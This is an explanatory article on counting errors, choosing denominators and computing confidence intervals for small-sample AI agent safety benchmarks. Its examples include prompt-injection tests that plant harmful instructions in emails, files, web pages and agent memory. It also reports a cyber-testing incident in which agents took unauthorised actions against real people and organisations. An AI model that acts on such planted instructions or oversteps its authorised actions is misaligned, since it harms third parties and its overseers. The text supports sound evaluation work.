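# Confidence Intervals and Error Accounting in Agent Safety Benchmarks with Small Samples

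## What an agent safety benchmark counts, and why its cells are small

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a file system, a browser or an email account, which it uses over many steps to finish a job. An agent safety benchmark gives an agent a fixed set of jobs and measures how often it does something unsafe, such as leaking a password or obeying an instruction that an attacker has planted in a web page. The results usually appear as a table of percentages, with the models down one side and the types of attack or harm across the top. Each percentage is often calculated from just 10 to 30 tests, so a gap between two models may be due to chance alone. Some of those tests also crash, time out or end in a state that nobody can grade, and two analysts who treat them differently can get different percentages from the same data.

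### How one run works

The basic unit is the run, which is one execution of one agent on one task, ending in a verdict or a failure. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) describes a joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes that has all the usual parts of such a benchmark. In one task, the agent works as a personal assistant at an invented company and has to schedule a meeting with an outside firm and email the attendees a summary of the previous meeting. The notes of that meeting include a private remark that the company may sue the firm. A safe agent leaves the remark out of everything it sends outside the company.

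The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model the task and its tools (the calendar, the mailbox and the folder of notes) and records each step. The model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result, repeating this until it finishes or reaches a limit (60 steps in Singapore's version, 150 messages in Korea's). The tools run in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the real world. In this test most were local copies of real services, though a few, such as the Slack messaging service, were live.

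The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether a run was unsafe. Here, another language model read the record of the run and checked it against the task's 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, some about correctness and some about safety. One safety criterion for the meeting task was that no email to the outside firm contained the private remark. A rule then combines the answers into one verdict. The institutes' strictest measure counts a run as fully safe only if it met every applicable safety criterion.

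Other frameworks have the same parts under different names. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, makes *Inspect*, the open-source software on which the Korean institute built its version. *Inspect* combines a dataset of tasks with a "solver" (the agent) and a "scorer" (the grader). *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, calls a run a "trial" and splits the harness into one part that administers and grades the tests and another that lets the model act as an agent. Anthropic adds that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and its harness together.

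An unsafe rate describes a model in a particular harness, and the joint test gives some support for this. Both institutes ran the same model 60 times on the same six Singapore scenarios. Singapore counted 35 runs as fully correct and fully safe, and Korea counted 21. Chance may explain part of the gap, but the two pipelines also differed in their tools, limits and how they simulated the user.

A scheduled run is any run the evaluation plan called for. A scored run ended with a usable verdict, safe or unsafe. An error run has no usable verdict because the model service, harness, sandbox or grader failed.

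### Why cells stay small

A cell is one entry of a results table, such as one model in one harm category. The size of the whole evaluation is a product:

scheduled runs = models × categories × tasks per category × attempts per task

Only the last two factors go into a cell, so an evaluation can have many runs in total but few in each cell. Baek and colleagues scheduled 10 runs for each pairing of 12 scenarios and three models, which makes 360 runs at each institute and 720 in all. The result for one model on one scenario in one pipeline still rests on 10 runs. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of attacks on healthcare agents, used 20 attacks per cell for each of five models and describes its per-model results as indicative only.

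More runs would enlarge the cells, but the main obstacle is money. A chatbot test can consist of one prompt and one answer, whereas each agent run requires a chain of model calls and tool calls. *Mid-Harness* (2026), a study of agents that work in a computer terminal, reports that every run needs a fresh container and that the median task took 7.2 minutes on one benchmark and 10.5 on another. The study stopped at three runs per task, citing cost. Using parallel machines can shorten the wait, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs that must be paid for.

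Published prices vary widely. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), a large standardised comparison, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or roughly $1.84 each. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, broke down costs from the same leaderboard and found that tasks asking an agent to fix real software bugs cost between $0.08 and $32.00 each, with a median of $3.26. (Ndzomga uses "run" for an agent's complete pass over a benchmark, so the word's meaning can differ between papers.) *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) spent about $115 on 156 runs and, like *Mid-Harness*, used only three per cell. *EarlyEval* (2026) found that one pass of one agent over a benchmark of software tasks with images could cost more than $2,200. All of these prices come from capability tests. Safety runs use the same machinery, and using a language model as the grader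 adds to the cost.

Tasks are also scarce. Ndzomga notes that agent benchmarks typically contain dozens to hundreds of tasks, whereas older language-model tests had thousands. If an evaluator divides 60 tasks evenly among six categories, each category has 10, and the only way to enlarge a cell without writing new tasks is to run the existing ones again.

### What to count

The unsafe rate is the number of unsafe runs divided by a stated denominator. Attack benchmarks usually call it the attack success rate (ASR). The numerator must count runs, but it is easy to count something else by mistake.

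UK AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes tests of seven models on cyber security challenges, with internet access on and some of the developers' safeguards off. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute catalogued 19 such actions.

Ten of the 122 runs, or 8.2%, contained an unsanctioned action. There were 19 such actions in total, an average of 0.16 per run. Writing this average as "16%" would make it look like a share of runs, nearly double the real share. The average could also exceed 1, since an agent can take many unsanctioned actions in a single run. The 19 actions were not independent evidence either, because UK AISI wrote that they "were not separate incidents" and that most arose from one sustained line of activity.

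The 8.2% pools runs from seven models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the count for the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5, as nine of 43 runs (21%). The count for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is one of 35 (3%), and for the other five models combined it is none of 44. Estimating the rate for a particular model requires using only that model's runs, which makes the sample smaller.

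A benchmark can also count individual safety criteria instead of runs. In Singapore's runs of its own scenarios, one model met every safety criterion in 33 of 60 runs, so 45% of its runs were unsafe if one failed criterion makes a run unsafe. The same model met 246 of the 283 criteria that applied, so it failed 13% of them. Both figures are correct for the same 60 runs, but a table that lists "13% unsafe" without the unit will mislead nearly all readers.

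A rate can also be based on tasks. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for cheating in attempts that had passed, and counted a task as a violation if any passing attempt on it cheated. This is a sensible way to find tasks that need repair, but the result depends on how many attempts each task got. If every attempt is unsafe with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one unsafe attempt in *k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.2, the same agent would have an expected rate of 20% with one attempt per task, 36% with two and 67% with five.

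Adaptive attacks raise the same problem, since one attack may involve several tries. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, counts the whole adaptive attack as one trial with a fixed budget. Any such convention can work if the evaluator chooses it before the runs start and states it beside the result.

### What a rate from 20 runs can tell

Suppose a cell has *n* scored runs and *k* of them were unsafe. The observed rate is *k*/*n*. What the reader wants to know is the underlying probability *p* that this agent, in this harness, on tasks like these, does something unsafe. The standard link between the two is the binomial model. It assumes that every run in the cell has the same probability *p* of being unsafe and that the outcome of one run has no bearing on another. The probability of exactly *k* unsafe runs is then

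P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* runs are the unsafe ones.

If an agent with a true unsafe rate of 25% is run 20 times, the most likely result is five unsafe runs, or exactly 25%, but the formula gives that result a probability of only 0.20. The probability that the cell will show either 10% or less or 40% or more is about the same (0.19). A reader who saw 10% for one model and 40% for another would probably conclude that the models differ, but the same agent can produce both results.

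The standard error puts this scatter into one number. It is the typical distance between the observed rate and *p* over repeated evaluations:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For *p* = 0.25 and *n* = 20, the standard error is 9.7 percentage points. It shrinks with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Reducing it to 2.5 points takes 300 runs per cell. For two models and six categories, that means 3,600 runs instead of 240, which at $1.84 each raises the cost from about $440 to about $6,600. At $32 per run, the most expensive model's cost per bug fix, the total would exceed $115,000. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark design for agents that operate computer networks, estimates that supporting a claim of less than 1% probability of damage takes a few hundred runs per cell.

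Evaluators don't know *p*, so they report a confidence interval, a range computed from *k* and *n*. *Why Trust Your Agent?* gives an example for its own cell size: a 20% success rate in 20 attacks has a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 42%. The 95% means that if someone repeated the evaluation many times and computed a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true *p*. The share that actually contains it is the method's coverage, and for some common formulas, coverage in small cells is well below the nominal 95%.

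A safe reading of the interval is that four unsafe runs in 20 are reasonably compatible with any true rate from about 8% to about 42%. That range includes both an agent that fails one time in twelve and one that fails two times in five. People often read the interval as a 95% probability that the true rate lies in that range, but the method does not justify this without an assumption about how plausible the various rates were before the test.

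The meaning of a confidence interval also depends on what would vary if the test were repeated. *Membrane* (2026), which tests a defence for agents, computed its intervals from a single pass over a fixed set of prompts, and states that they describe the uncertainty from sampling those prompts, not the variation from one run to the next. A binomial interval also does not account for grading mistakes, or for the possibility that runs lost to errors would have had different results from the scored runs.

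The binomial assumptions are only approximately true of agents. Anthropic's guide notes that an agent may succeed 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, so the tasks in a 10-task cell rarely share one success probability. Runs can also fail to be independent. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) therefore treats runs on variants of the same case as related, and in the UK test some agents found and used material that other agents had left behind. The binomial model is still the right place to start with a single small cell, but its interval doesn't capture all of the uncertainty.

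### An invented dataset

The counts below are invented, and all the worked calculations that follow use them. Two models, A and B, each attempt 10 tasks in each of six harm categories. Each model attempts every task twice, which makes 20 scheduled runs per cell and 120 per model.

| Category | A: unsafe | A: safe | A: error | B: unsafe | B: safe | B: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
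| 2 | 1 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 14 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 17 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| 6 | 14 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 86 | 4 | 24 | 72 | 24 |

Model B has fewer unsafe runs than Model A, 24 against 30, and does not have more in any category. It also has 24 error runs, six times as many as Model A. Sixteen of these are in categories 1 and 6, where Model A had its fewest and most unsafe runs, respectively. In category 6, eight of Model B's runs never reached a verdict, and all the runs that did were unsafe. We can't tell from these counts alone which model is safer.

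## Recording how every run ended

Model B's 24 error runs are hard to interpret until the evaluator knows what ended each one. The evaluator should assign every scheduled run exactly one outcome (unsafe, safe or error) and a cause before computing any rate. Someone who classifies doubtful runs after seeing the percentages can easily favour the result they hoped for, even unintentionally.

### A fixed order of rules

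A single run can fit more than one category. For example, an agent might email a password to an outsider at step 12 and lose its sandbox at step 15, which makes the run both unsafe and crashed. The rules for sorting runs therefore need an order of priority, so that two people who sort the same runs get the same result.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), a comparison of harnesses for coding agents, classifies each run by checking first for software exceptions. A run that raised a timeout exception counts as a timeout, and one whose environment failed to build counts as an error. Only runs without an exception are scored on whether the agent solved the task. The researchers also reviewed a random 20% sample by hand.

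In a safety benchmark, this order would record the emailed password as a "sandbox failure". It can also lose information in capability tests. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of agents that work in a computer terminal, graded the state that timed-out agents left behind, and 11.8% of those graded runs passed.

A better order for safety tests is:

1. If no record of the run exists, the outcome is error.
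2. If the grader finds an unsafe act in the record, the outcome is unsafe, whatever ended the run.
3. If something other than the agent cut the run short or prevented grading, the outcome is error.
4. In all other cases, the outcome is safe.

Rule 2 can inflate the unsafe rate, because a crashed run can count as unsafe but not as safe. Suppose 30% of an agent's runs contain an unsafe act, and 10 of its 20 runs crash just after the point where that act would occur. The 10 complete runs give three unsafe and seven safe, and the 10 crashed runs give three unsafe and seven errors. Six of the 13 scored runs are then unsafe, or 46% instead of the true 30%. I would still keep the rule, because a password leaked before a crash has still been leaked, but the evaluator should mark which unsafe verdicts came from crashed runs. An analyst can then exclude all the crashed runs and see how much the rate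 changes (here, from 46% back to 30%).

### Agent, harness or grader

Rules 3 and 4 depend on who or what was responsible for the ending. The table gives a default for each common cause. "Verdict" means the grader judges what the agent did. An unsafe act earlier in the run overrides every default.

| What ended the run | Default | Reason to decide otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model service error or timeout | Error | The agent's own conduct caused it |
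| Dead sandbox | Error | The agent's own commands broke it |
| Harness bug | Error | None |
| Step, token or time limit | Verdict | The limit was too low, or waiting used up the time |
| Malformed tool call | Verdict | The harness garbled a valid call |
| Empty answer | Verdict | The service or harness lost the answer |
| Model refusal | Verdict, usually safe | None |
| Provider content filter | Depends on the question | See the worked case below |
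| Unreadable grader output | Error | A second grading of the same record succeeds |
| Missing log | Error | Someone recovers the log |

**Service, sandbox and harness.** *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of terminal tasks, counts an attempt as an error only if the harness fails before the agent can start. Its errors were terminal sessions that didn't open, containers that took too long to start and agents that failed to install. This definition is easy to apply, but it doesn't cover a model service that goes down at step 30. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, divides runs by what was responsible for the failure. It leaves infrastructure failures unscored and counts wrong decisions, invalid tool calls and budgets that the agent itself used up as agent failures. Long safety runs need the second kind of rule because their services often fail partway through.

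The share of runs affected varies widely between papers. *From Evidence to Action* lost 11 of the 2,073 runs planned for its additional experiments. *Benchmarks as Software* filtered out infrastructure failures, which made up roughly 27% of its initial trials.

Evaluators may disagree about how to classify a run that ended in a sandbox crash, because an agent can crash its own sandbox, for instance by deleting a system file or filling the memory. If the benchmark counts destructive commands as unsafe, a crash caused by one is an unsafe result. Otherwise, one evaluator may blame the agent for the command, and another may blame whoever gave the sandbox too little memory for ordinary work. Evaluators can usually resolve this by reading the last few commands in the record.

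Harness bugs are harder to spot, since they can look like bad behaviour by the agent. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, converted more than 80 benchmarks to a common format and then had people audit the hardest tasks. Four tasks from one benchmark reached human review, and in all four the converted version never triggered the simulated events that the grading program was waiting for, so every attempt timed out whatever the agent did. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) for *Inspect* lists a 16 September fix for a bug that made some sandboxed agents stall after one turn if the model called a tool. A stalled agent does nothing harmful, so a safety grader would probably pass it. Evaluators should check for suspiciously short runs and for tasks on which every model's run ends the same way.

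When a run hits a step, token, cost or time limit, *Inspect* ends it early but still scores it, as UK AISI's *Setting Limits* explains. *TerminalWorld* counts running out of time as a failure. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) leaves timeouts and exhausted resources out of its breakdown of failures, on the grounds that they reflect the environment and not the agent's reasoning. Both approaches are defensible. Counting the run against the agent is fair if it repeated the same search for 60 steps, but not if it was given 20 steps for a job that needs 40.

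Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, a guide for people who write tests in *Inspect*, recommends checking this in advance by having a capable model attempt the task and recording how many turns, tokens and seconds it uses. Evaluators should also record which limit the run reached. *Inspect*'s time limit counts all clock time, including waiting for an overloaded model service, while its "working limit" excludes most waiting. If a run spent most of its 15 minutes in a queue, evaluators can learn little about the agent from the fact that it reached the time limit.

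In a safety test, an agent may also reach a limit before it meets any danger. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), which plants malicious content in phone apps, removes runs in which the agent wasn't capable enough to reach that content, so that incompetence isn't counted as safety. Evaluators can only do this if they record how far each run got.

**Malformed calls and empty answers** are the agent's own output, so runs that end in them normally still get a verdict. They lower the score in a capability test but can raise it in a safety test, because an agent that can't write a valid tool call can't send the password either. Such a run is correctly recorded as "safe", but it is poor evidence about the next version of the model, which may be able to format its calls correctly.

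**Refusals by the model.** A run in which the model declines in its own words still gets a verdict, because the refusal is the model's own behaviour, but the verdict shouldn't depend only on what the model said. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* examined ASB, an attack benchmark that counts an attack as successful once the agent calls the harmful tool, even if the agent also refuses. Between 5% and 28% of the successes included a refusal. The study therefore reported a second rate, which counts only attacks where the agent never refused. The original rule is right for a leaked password, since a refusal doesn't undo the leak. The stricter count is more useful for testing whether an agent persists in harmful behaviour.

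If a grading model's output contains no readable verdict, the failure is in the measurement, not the agent. Sorting runs by how they ended can't detect a verdict that is readable but wrong. Content filters can also block the grader, because its prompt contains the harmful material it has to judge. DataRobot's *safety_refusal*, which documents a test of this kind, treats these cases as inconclusive instead of scoring them zero. Grading failures are often the easiest losses to repair, because a second grader can read the saved record of the run.

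**Missing logs.** A run that left no record still belongs in the count. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains that if the process running an evaluation dies, the log file will lack any samples that were still running and any completed ones that *Inspect* hadn't yet written to it. *Inspect* keeps a separate copy of the unwritten data on disk for three days, which an evaluator can use to rebuild the log.

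### How *Inspect* records an ending

*Inspect* calls a task a "sample" and repeated attempts at it "epochs", so with one epoch a sample is a single run. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives its scorer (the grader) three main ways to record what happened:

- It can return a score, which enters the denominator.
- It can raise an error if scoring itself breaks, for example because the grader's model service is down. *Inspect* stores the error with the sample, and that scorer gives no score.
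- It can return an "unscored" result if it ran normally but couldn't reach a verdict. *Inspect* stores this as NaN ("not a number") and leaves it out of the metrics.

The documentation works through an evaluation with four samples:

| Sample | What happened | Value | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct answer | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Incorrect answer | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | Scoring raised an error | None | No |
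| 4 | Grader's verdict was unreadable | NaN | No |

The accuracy is 1/2. *Inspect* reports two scored samples and one unscored sample. The fourth sample appears only as an error attached to sample 3, so a reader who checks only the two summary counts will miss it.

The example assumes that the evaluation continues after an error. By default, *fail_on_error* stops the whole evaluation at the first sample error. Turning it off lets the evaluation continue however many samples have errors, and setting it to a proportion such as 0.1 allows errors in up to 10% of samples. The example has one error in four samples, or 25%, so the evaluation would fail at that setting too.

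If an error occurs while the agent is still working, the setting *score_on_error* makes the scorer score whatever the agent had done by then, so the sample counts in the denominator. If sample 3 had crashed partway through and the scorer had marked its partial work incorrect, there would be three scored samples and the accuracy would be 1/3. *Inspect* keeps the error on record beside the score.

This is a cautious choice for a capability test, since crashes lower the result. In a test that scores 1 for an unsafe act and 0 for none, the same setting can make an agent look safer than it is, because an agent that crashes at step 2 has usually done nothing unsafe yet and gets a 0. A safety evaluator can use *score_on_error* to find unsafe acts in crashed runs, but should move crashed runs with no unsafe act back to the error column, as rule 3 requires.

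Two other features can make runs disappear or change. First, a scorer can return nothing, which UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* recommends for samples outside the scorer's scope, such as an essay question given to a scorer that tests code. These samples don't add to the unscored count, so a scorer that returns nothing by mistake is hard to detect. Second, the setting *retry_on_error* can rerun a sample after an error, and if the grader's model service caused the error, *Inspect* may rerun the agent too. An agent that leaked a password the first time could behave well the second time, so the grader's connection error would change the published verdict. Saving the record of the first run and grading it again avoids this.

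### How averaging hides lost attempts

When a task has several attempts, *Inspect* first combines their scores into one score per task, by default the mean of the scored attempts. If one of two attempts is correct and the grader's verdict on the other is unreadable, the task's score is 1.0. The summary then shows one scored sample and no unscored samples, although half the attempts have no score.

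In the invented dataset, Model B made two attempts at each of 10 tasks in category 6, resulting in 12 unsafe runs and eight error runs. Suppose all eight errors were unreadable grader verdicts and each unsafe run is scored as 1. If the errors fell on eight different tasks, every task would still have at least one scored attempt, and *Inspect* would report 10 scored samples and none unscored. If they fell on both attempts at four tasks, it would report six scored samples and four unscored. In both cases, eight runs are lost and the average score is 1.0.

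Averaging by task can also shift the rate, because when one of a task's two attempts ends in an error, the other gets the weight of two. In category 3, Model A has five unsafe runs, 14 safe runs and one error run, so 5/19 (26%) of its scored runs were unsafe. If the other attempt at the task with the error was unsafe, that task scores 1 and the mean over the 10 tasks is 30%. If it was safe, the mean is 25%.

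Changing how attempts are combined doesn't necessarily help. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists a "majority" option, which returns the score that more than half of the attempts received and otherwise marks the task as unscored. If one of two attempts is unsafe and the other is safe, the task is marked as unscored even though both attempts have valid verdicts.

The individual scores remain in the log, and evaluators should use them to count outcomes and identify causes before combining attempts. *Inspect* has standard labels for the reason behind a score, such as *no_response* for an empty answer and *grader_failed* for an unusable verdict, but combining attempts can discard these labels if they differ between attempts.

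### Runs stopped by a provider's filter

Several companies that sell access to models also run separate safety filters, which can block a request regardless of how the model would have answered. These stops are the hardest endings to classify, partly because they don't look alike. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents in business settings, found three forms. Anthropic's service returned a special stop reason and no content, OpenAI's failed the call with a message about cybersecurity risk, and Gemini's returned a sentence stating that its filters had blocked the request. A carelessly written script could record these as an empty answer, a service error and a refusal by the model, respectively.

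Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* confirms that a stop by its filter arrives as a normal, successful response, before any output or partway through it, and that harmless work can trigger the filter. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) separates filter stops from the model's own refusals by searching the raw record of each run for wording or codes specific to each provider, which is more reliable than a general search for apologies.

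Suppose a cell has 20 scheduled runs. Six are unsafe, six are safe, and a provider's filter stopped the other eight before the agent did anything unsafe.

- If the stops count as safe, the unsafe rate is 6/20, or 30%.
- If the evaluator drops the stops, the unsafe rate is 6/12, or 50%.

The 30% estimates how often the deployed system does something unsafe when given tasks like these. The filter is part of that system, and it stopped eight runs. *ORBIT-Q* (2026), a quantum programming benchmark, likewise describes its results as measuring the whole agent system, including its safety classifiers. A company deciding whether to deploy the product with this filter needs this estimate.

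The 50% is an estimate of how often a run is unsafe once the filter has let it through. This figure is useful for deciding whether to add a second safeguard behind the filter.

Neither figure is an estimate of the model's rate without its filter. The filter presumably doesn't stop runs at random, so the 12 runs it let through may be milder than the eight it stopped. Estimating the unfiltered rate requires running the model with the filter off, much as the UK institute ran its cyber tests with some of the developers' safeguards off.

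The 30% also depends on stopped runs staying stopped, which they don't always do. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find flaws in mobile software, recorded 24 runs of one agent in which the provider blocked at least one turn. The block was the last event in only 20 of them, and four of the 24 still triggered one of the benchmark's probes for a successful exploit. The study noted the block but scored each run by the probe result, as rule 2 would require.

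A blocked request may also go to another model. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents under security policies, kept the vendor's normal setup, where Claude Opus 4.8 answers requests that Claude Fable 5's filter declines. The results therefore describe the product a customer would use, but they partly reflect Opus 4.8. *Inspect* records these handovers, so an evaluator can list the affected runs.

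By default, *Inspect* doesn't treat a filter stop as an error and scores whatever the agent had produced. In a capability test, the score is usually zero, which UK AISI's *Fallbacks* calls "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". In a test that scores unsafe acts as 1, the zero looks like good behaviour, and the cell above comes out at 30%. The setting *fail_on_refusal*, which UK AISI added on 16 September 2026, turns each filter stop into a sample error. If *fail_on_error* is off, the evaluation continues and the cell comes out at 50%. The *fail_on_refusal* setting also applies to the grading model's refusals unless the evaluator exempts that model.

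Software updates can make the same change without anyone choosing it. Until 25 September 2026, one type of safety refusal from xAI's Grok caused *Inspect* to fail the sample. Since then, *Inspect* has treated it as a filter stop and scored the run, and on 1 October it began doing the same for OpenAI's blocks on biological risks. If the eight stops in the example had been of either type, an upgrade between two evaluations could have cut the unsafe rate from 50% to 30% with no change in the agent.

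Evaluators should decide before the runs start whether the main result will count blocked runs as stops or exclude them, and publish the other figure beside it. *DEPUTYBENCH* reported its safety results both ways, and no model changed rank. It also checked that no block on a suspicious task came after the harmful action.

### The run ledger

A ledger is a table with one row for every scheduled run. The evaluator should create the rows from the evaluation plan, before the first run starts. A table built afterwards from the log files can't show a run that has no log. These are four invented rows from a test that plants malicious instructions in an agent's mailbox:

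| Task | Attempt | Outcome | Cause | Stage reached | Retries | Unsafe act before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Safe | Finished | Read planted email | 0 | Not applicable |
| 3 | 2 | Unsafe | Sandbox died | Sent password | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | Error | Model service timed out | Opened mailbox | 2 | No |
| 4 | 2 | Error | Grader output unreadable | Finished | 0 | Unknown |

The outcome column takes only three values, and the cause column gives the detail. Because the two are separate, a reader can reclassify all the filter stops or step limits at once and recompute the rate. The "stage reached" column distinguishes an agent that resisted the planted email from one that never opened it. The retry count matters because a run that needed three tries had three chances to end differently. The ledger should link to the record of every try, including the failed ones. The last column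 needs an "unknown" value, since "no" would imply that somebody had checked. If the table covers several models, each row also needs the model, the category and the harness version.

The final check is arithmetic:

unsafe + safe + error = scheduled runs

The outcome counts have to add up to the planned number of runs in every cell as well as in the total, because a run missing from one cell can cancel out a duplicate in another. For Model B, category 6 gives 12 + 0 + 8 = 20 and the total gives 24 + 72 + 24 = 120. The planned number should come from the design of the evaluation. *BioSecBench-Refusal* ran 16 combinations of model and harness three times on each of 107 tests, which makes 5,136 runs. It reports 4,627 scored verdicts, so 509 runs, or about 10%, ended without a scored verdict.

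If the sum falls short, some runs have no row or no outcome, and the evaluator has to find them before going further. This check is necessary even when the log is marked "success". After a crash, an evaluator can have *Inspect* close the unfinished samples as errors, and the recovered log may then be marked "success" even though some of its runs have no verdict.

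## Choosing the denominator

Once every scheduled run has an outcome, the evaluator knows how many were unsafe and has to decide what to divide that number by. Agent safety papers use four main denominators:

| Denominator | What the rate estimates | Runs left out |
|---|---|---|
| All scheduled runs | How often a planned run produces an observed unsafe act | None |
| Scored runs | How often a run with a verdict is unsafe | Error runs |
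| Runs in which the agent met the attack | How often the agent gives way once the harmful content reaches it | Error runs, and runs in which the agent never opened the planted email, file or page |
| Runs in which the agent finished its task | How often a finished job comes with an unsafe act | Every unfinished run, safe or unsafe |

The first two denominators need only the ledger's outcome column. The third also needs the "stage reached" column, and the fourth needs a separate verdict on whether the agent completed the task. A run that the evaluator retried counts once in the scheduled total because it was planned once.

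### Dropping the error runs

Suppose an evaluator scheduled *N* runs, *u* of them were unsafe, and a share *e* ended as errors. The unsafe rate over scheduled runs is *u*/*N*. There are *N*(1 − *e*) scored runs, so the filtered rate is

*u* / (*N*(1 − *e*)) = (*u*/*N*) / (1 − *e*)

Filtering divides the unsafe rate by 1 − *e*, which is never more than 1, so it can't lower the rate. It leaves the rate unchanged if there were no errors or no unsafe runs. Otherwise, it multiplies the rate by 1.05 with 5% errors, 1.25 with 20% and 1.67 with 40%. The model with the highest error rate therefore gets the largest proportional increase.

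In the invented dataset, Model A lost four of its 120 scheduled runs. Its unsafe rate is 25.0% (30/120) over scheduled runs and 25.9% (30/116) over scored runs. Model B lost 24 of its 120 runs, so its rate rises from 20.0% (24/120) to 25.0% (24/96). Excluding the lost runs shrinks the gap between the models from 5.0 percentage points to 0.9, with no change in either model's behavior.

The effect is larger in single cells. In category 6, Model B's unsafe rate is 12/20 (60%) over scheduled runs and 12/12 (100%) over scored runs. Model A's is 14/20 (70%) and 14/18 (78%). Model B therefore looks safer than Model A over scheduled runs but less safe over scored runs. Model B also lost eight runs in category 1, but it had no unsafe runs, so its rate is 0% with either denominator.

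Both rates depend on an assumption about the error runs. Dividing by scheduled runs amounts to counting every error run as safe, while dividing by scored runs amounts to assuming that the error runs would have been unsafe as often as the scored ones. For Model B in category 6, the first assumption is hard to believe, because all 12 runs that reached a verdict were unsafe. The second could also be wrong if the errors occurred on the milder tasks. Without more information about the error runs, the rate over scheduled runs is best read as a minimum, because some of the error runs might also have been unsafe.

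An evaluator can keep errors in the denominator without giving the system credit for them. In *ZeroGate*, Wang (2026) tested software that checks an agent's action against an earlier approval before letting it through. Each method received 1,460 inputs, of which it should have blocked 1,360 and allowed 100. If a method crashed on an input it should have blocked, Wang kept the input in the denominator but did not count the crash as a correct rejection. The error count has to appear beside the rate. For inputs that the software should allow, Wang also permits an overall failure rate that adds crashes to wrongful blocks, provided the label makes this clear. This makes sense because the user's legitimate action doesn't go through in either case.

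The same approach works for a safety benchmark. Model B's result in category 6 becomes 60% unsafe, 0% safe and 40% error. A reader who sees all three shares is unlikely to assume that the agent behaved well in the remaining 40% of runs.

### How lost runs change the weights

Filtering also changes how much each category counts towards a model's total. Both models have 20 scheduled runs in every category, so each category starts with one-sixth (16.7%) of the weight. After filtering, Model B has 12 scored runs in each of categories 1 and 6 and 18 in each of the others. If the evaluator pools all 96 scored runs, categories 1 and 6 each have 12.5% of the weight and the others each have 18.75%.

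Model B's most unsafe category has therefore lost a quarter of its weight. Averaging the six filtered cell rates restores equal weights and gives a different total:

| Unsafe rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled runs, pooled or averaged over cells | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| Scored runs, pooled | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Scored runs, averaged over cells | 26.6% | 27.8% |

Model B looks safer in the first two rows and less safe in the third. Pooling and averaging give the same result over scheduled runs because every cell has the same number of runs. They differ only when errors leave the cells with unequal numbers of runs.

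The shift can also go the other way. Suppose all 16 errors from categories 1 and 6 had fallen in category 1, and category 6 had ended with 12 unsafe runs and eight safe ones. Model B would still have 24 unsafe runs among 96 scored runs, a pooled rate of 25.0%. The average over cells would be lower, at 21.1%, because pooling would now underweight the category with no unsafe runs. The pooled rate therefore doesn't show whether errors were concentrated in a model's safest category or its least safe one.

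An evaluator may have good reasons to give some harms more weight than others, but the purpose of the evaluation should determine those weights, not which sandboxes crashed.

### Several rates from 6,560 runs

In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) published enough counts to compare all four denominators on real data. They made 328 attack cases from 76 office tasks, such as combining several policy files into a staff manual. Each case has a harmful instruction in one of six places: the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page, an add-on "skill", the agent's memory or an external tool service. They ran each case once on all 20 combinations of four harnesses and five models, for a total of 6,560 runs.

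A checking program, which the agent could not see, looked for signs of unsafe behaviour that the researchers had specified in advance. One such sign made the run unsafe, even if the agent finished its job or the run later failed. Every run went into one of five groups:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Unsafe | 4,461 |
| Safe, with an explicit defence | 356 |
| Safe, met the attack, no explicit defence | 1,072 |
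| Safe, no confirmed contact with the attack | 543 |
| Inconclusive | 128 |
| Total | 6,560 |

An explicit defence means the record shows the agent recognising the risk and taking a protective step, such as refusing or filtering out the harmful part. A language model made this judgement for runs that the checking program had already passed. The 128 inconclusive runs are error runs, and in 97 of them the system failed to export the agent's files at the end.

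The benchmark's three main safety figures all come from these counts:

- The attack success rate is unsafe runs over all runs: 4,461/6,560 = 68.00%.
- The conditional attack success rate leaves out the inconclusive runs and the safe runs without confirmed contact: 4,461/(4,461 + 356 + 1,072) = 4,461/5,889 = 75.75%.
- The safe handling rate is the share of conclusive runs in which the agent defended itself or met the attack safely: (356 + 1,072)/(6,560 − 128) = 1,428/6,432 = 22.20%.

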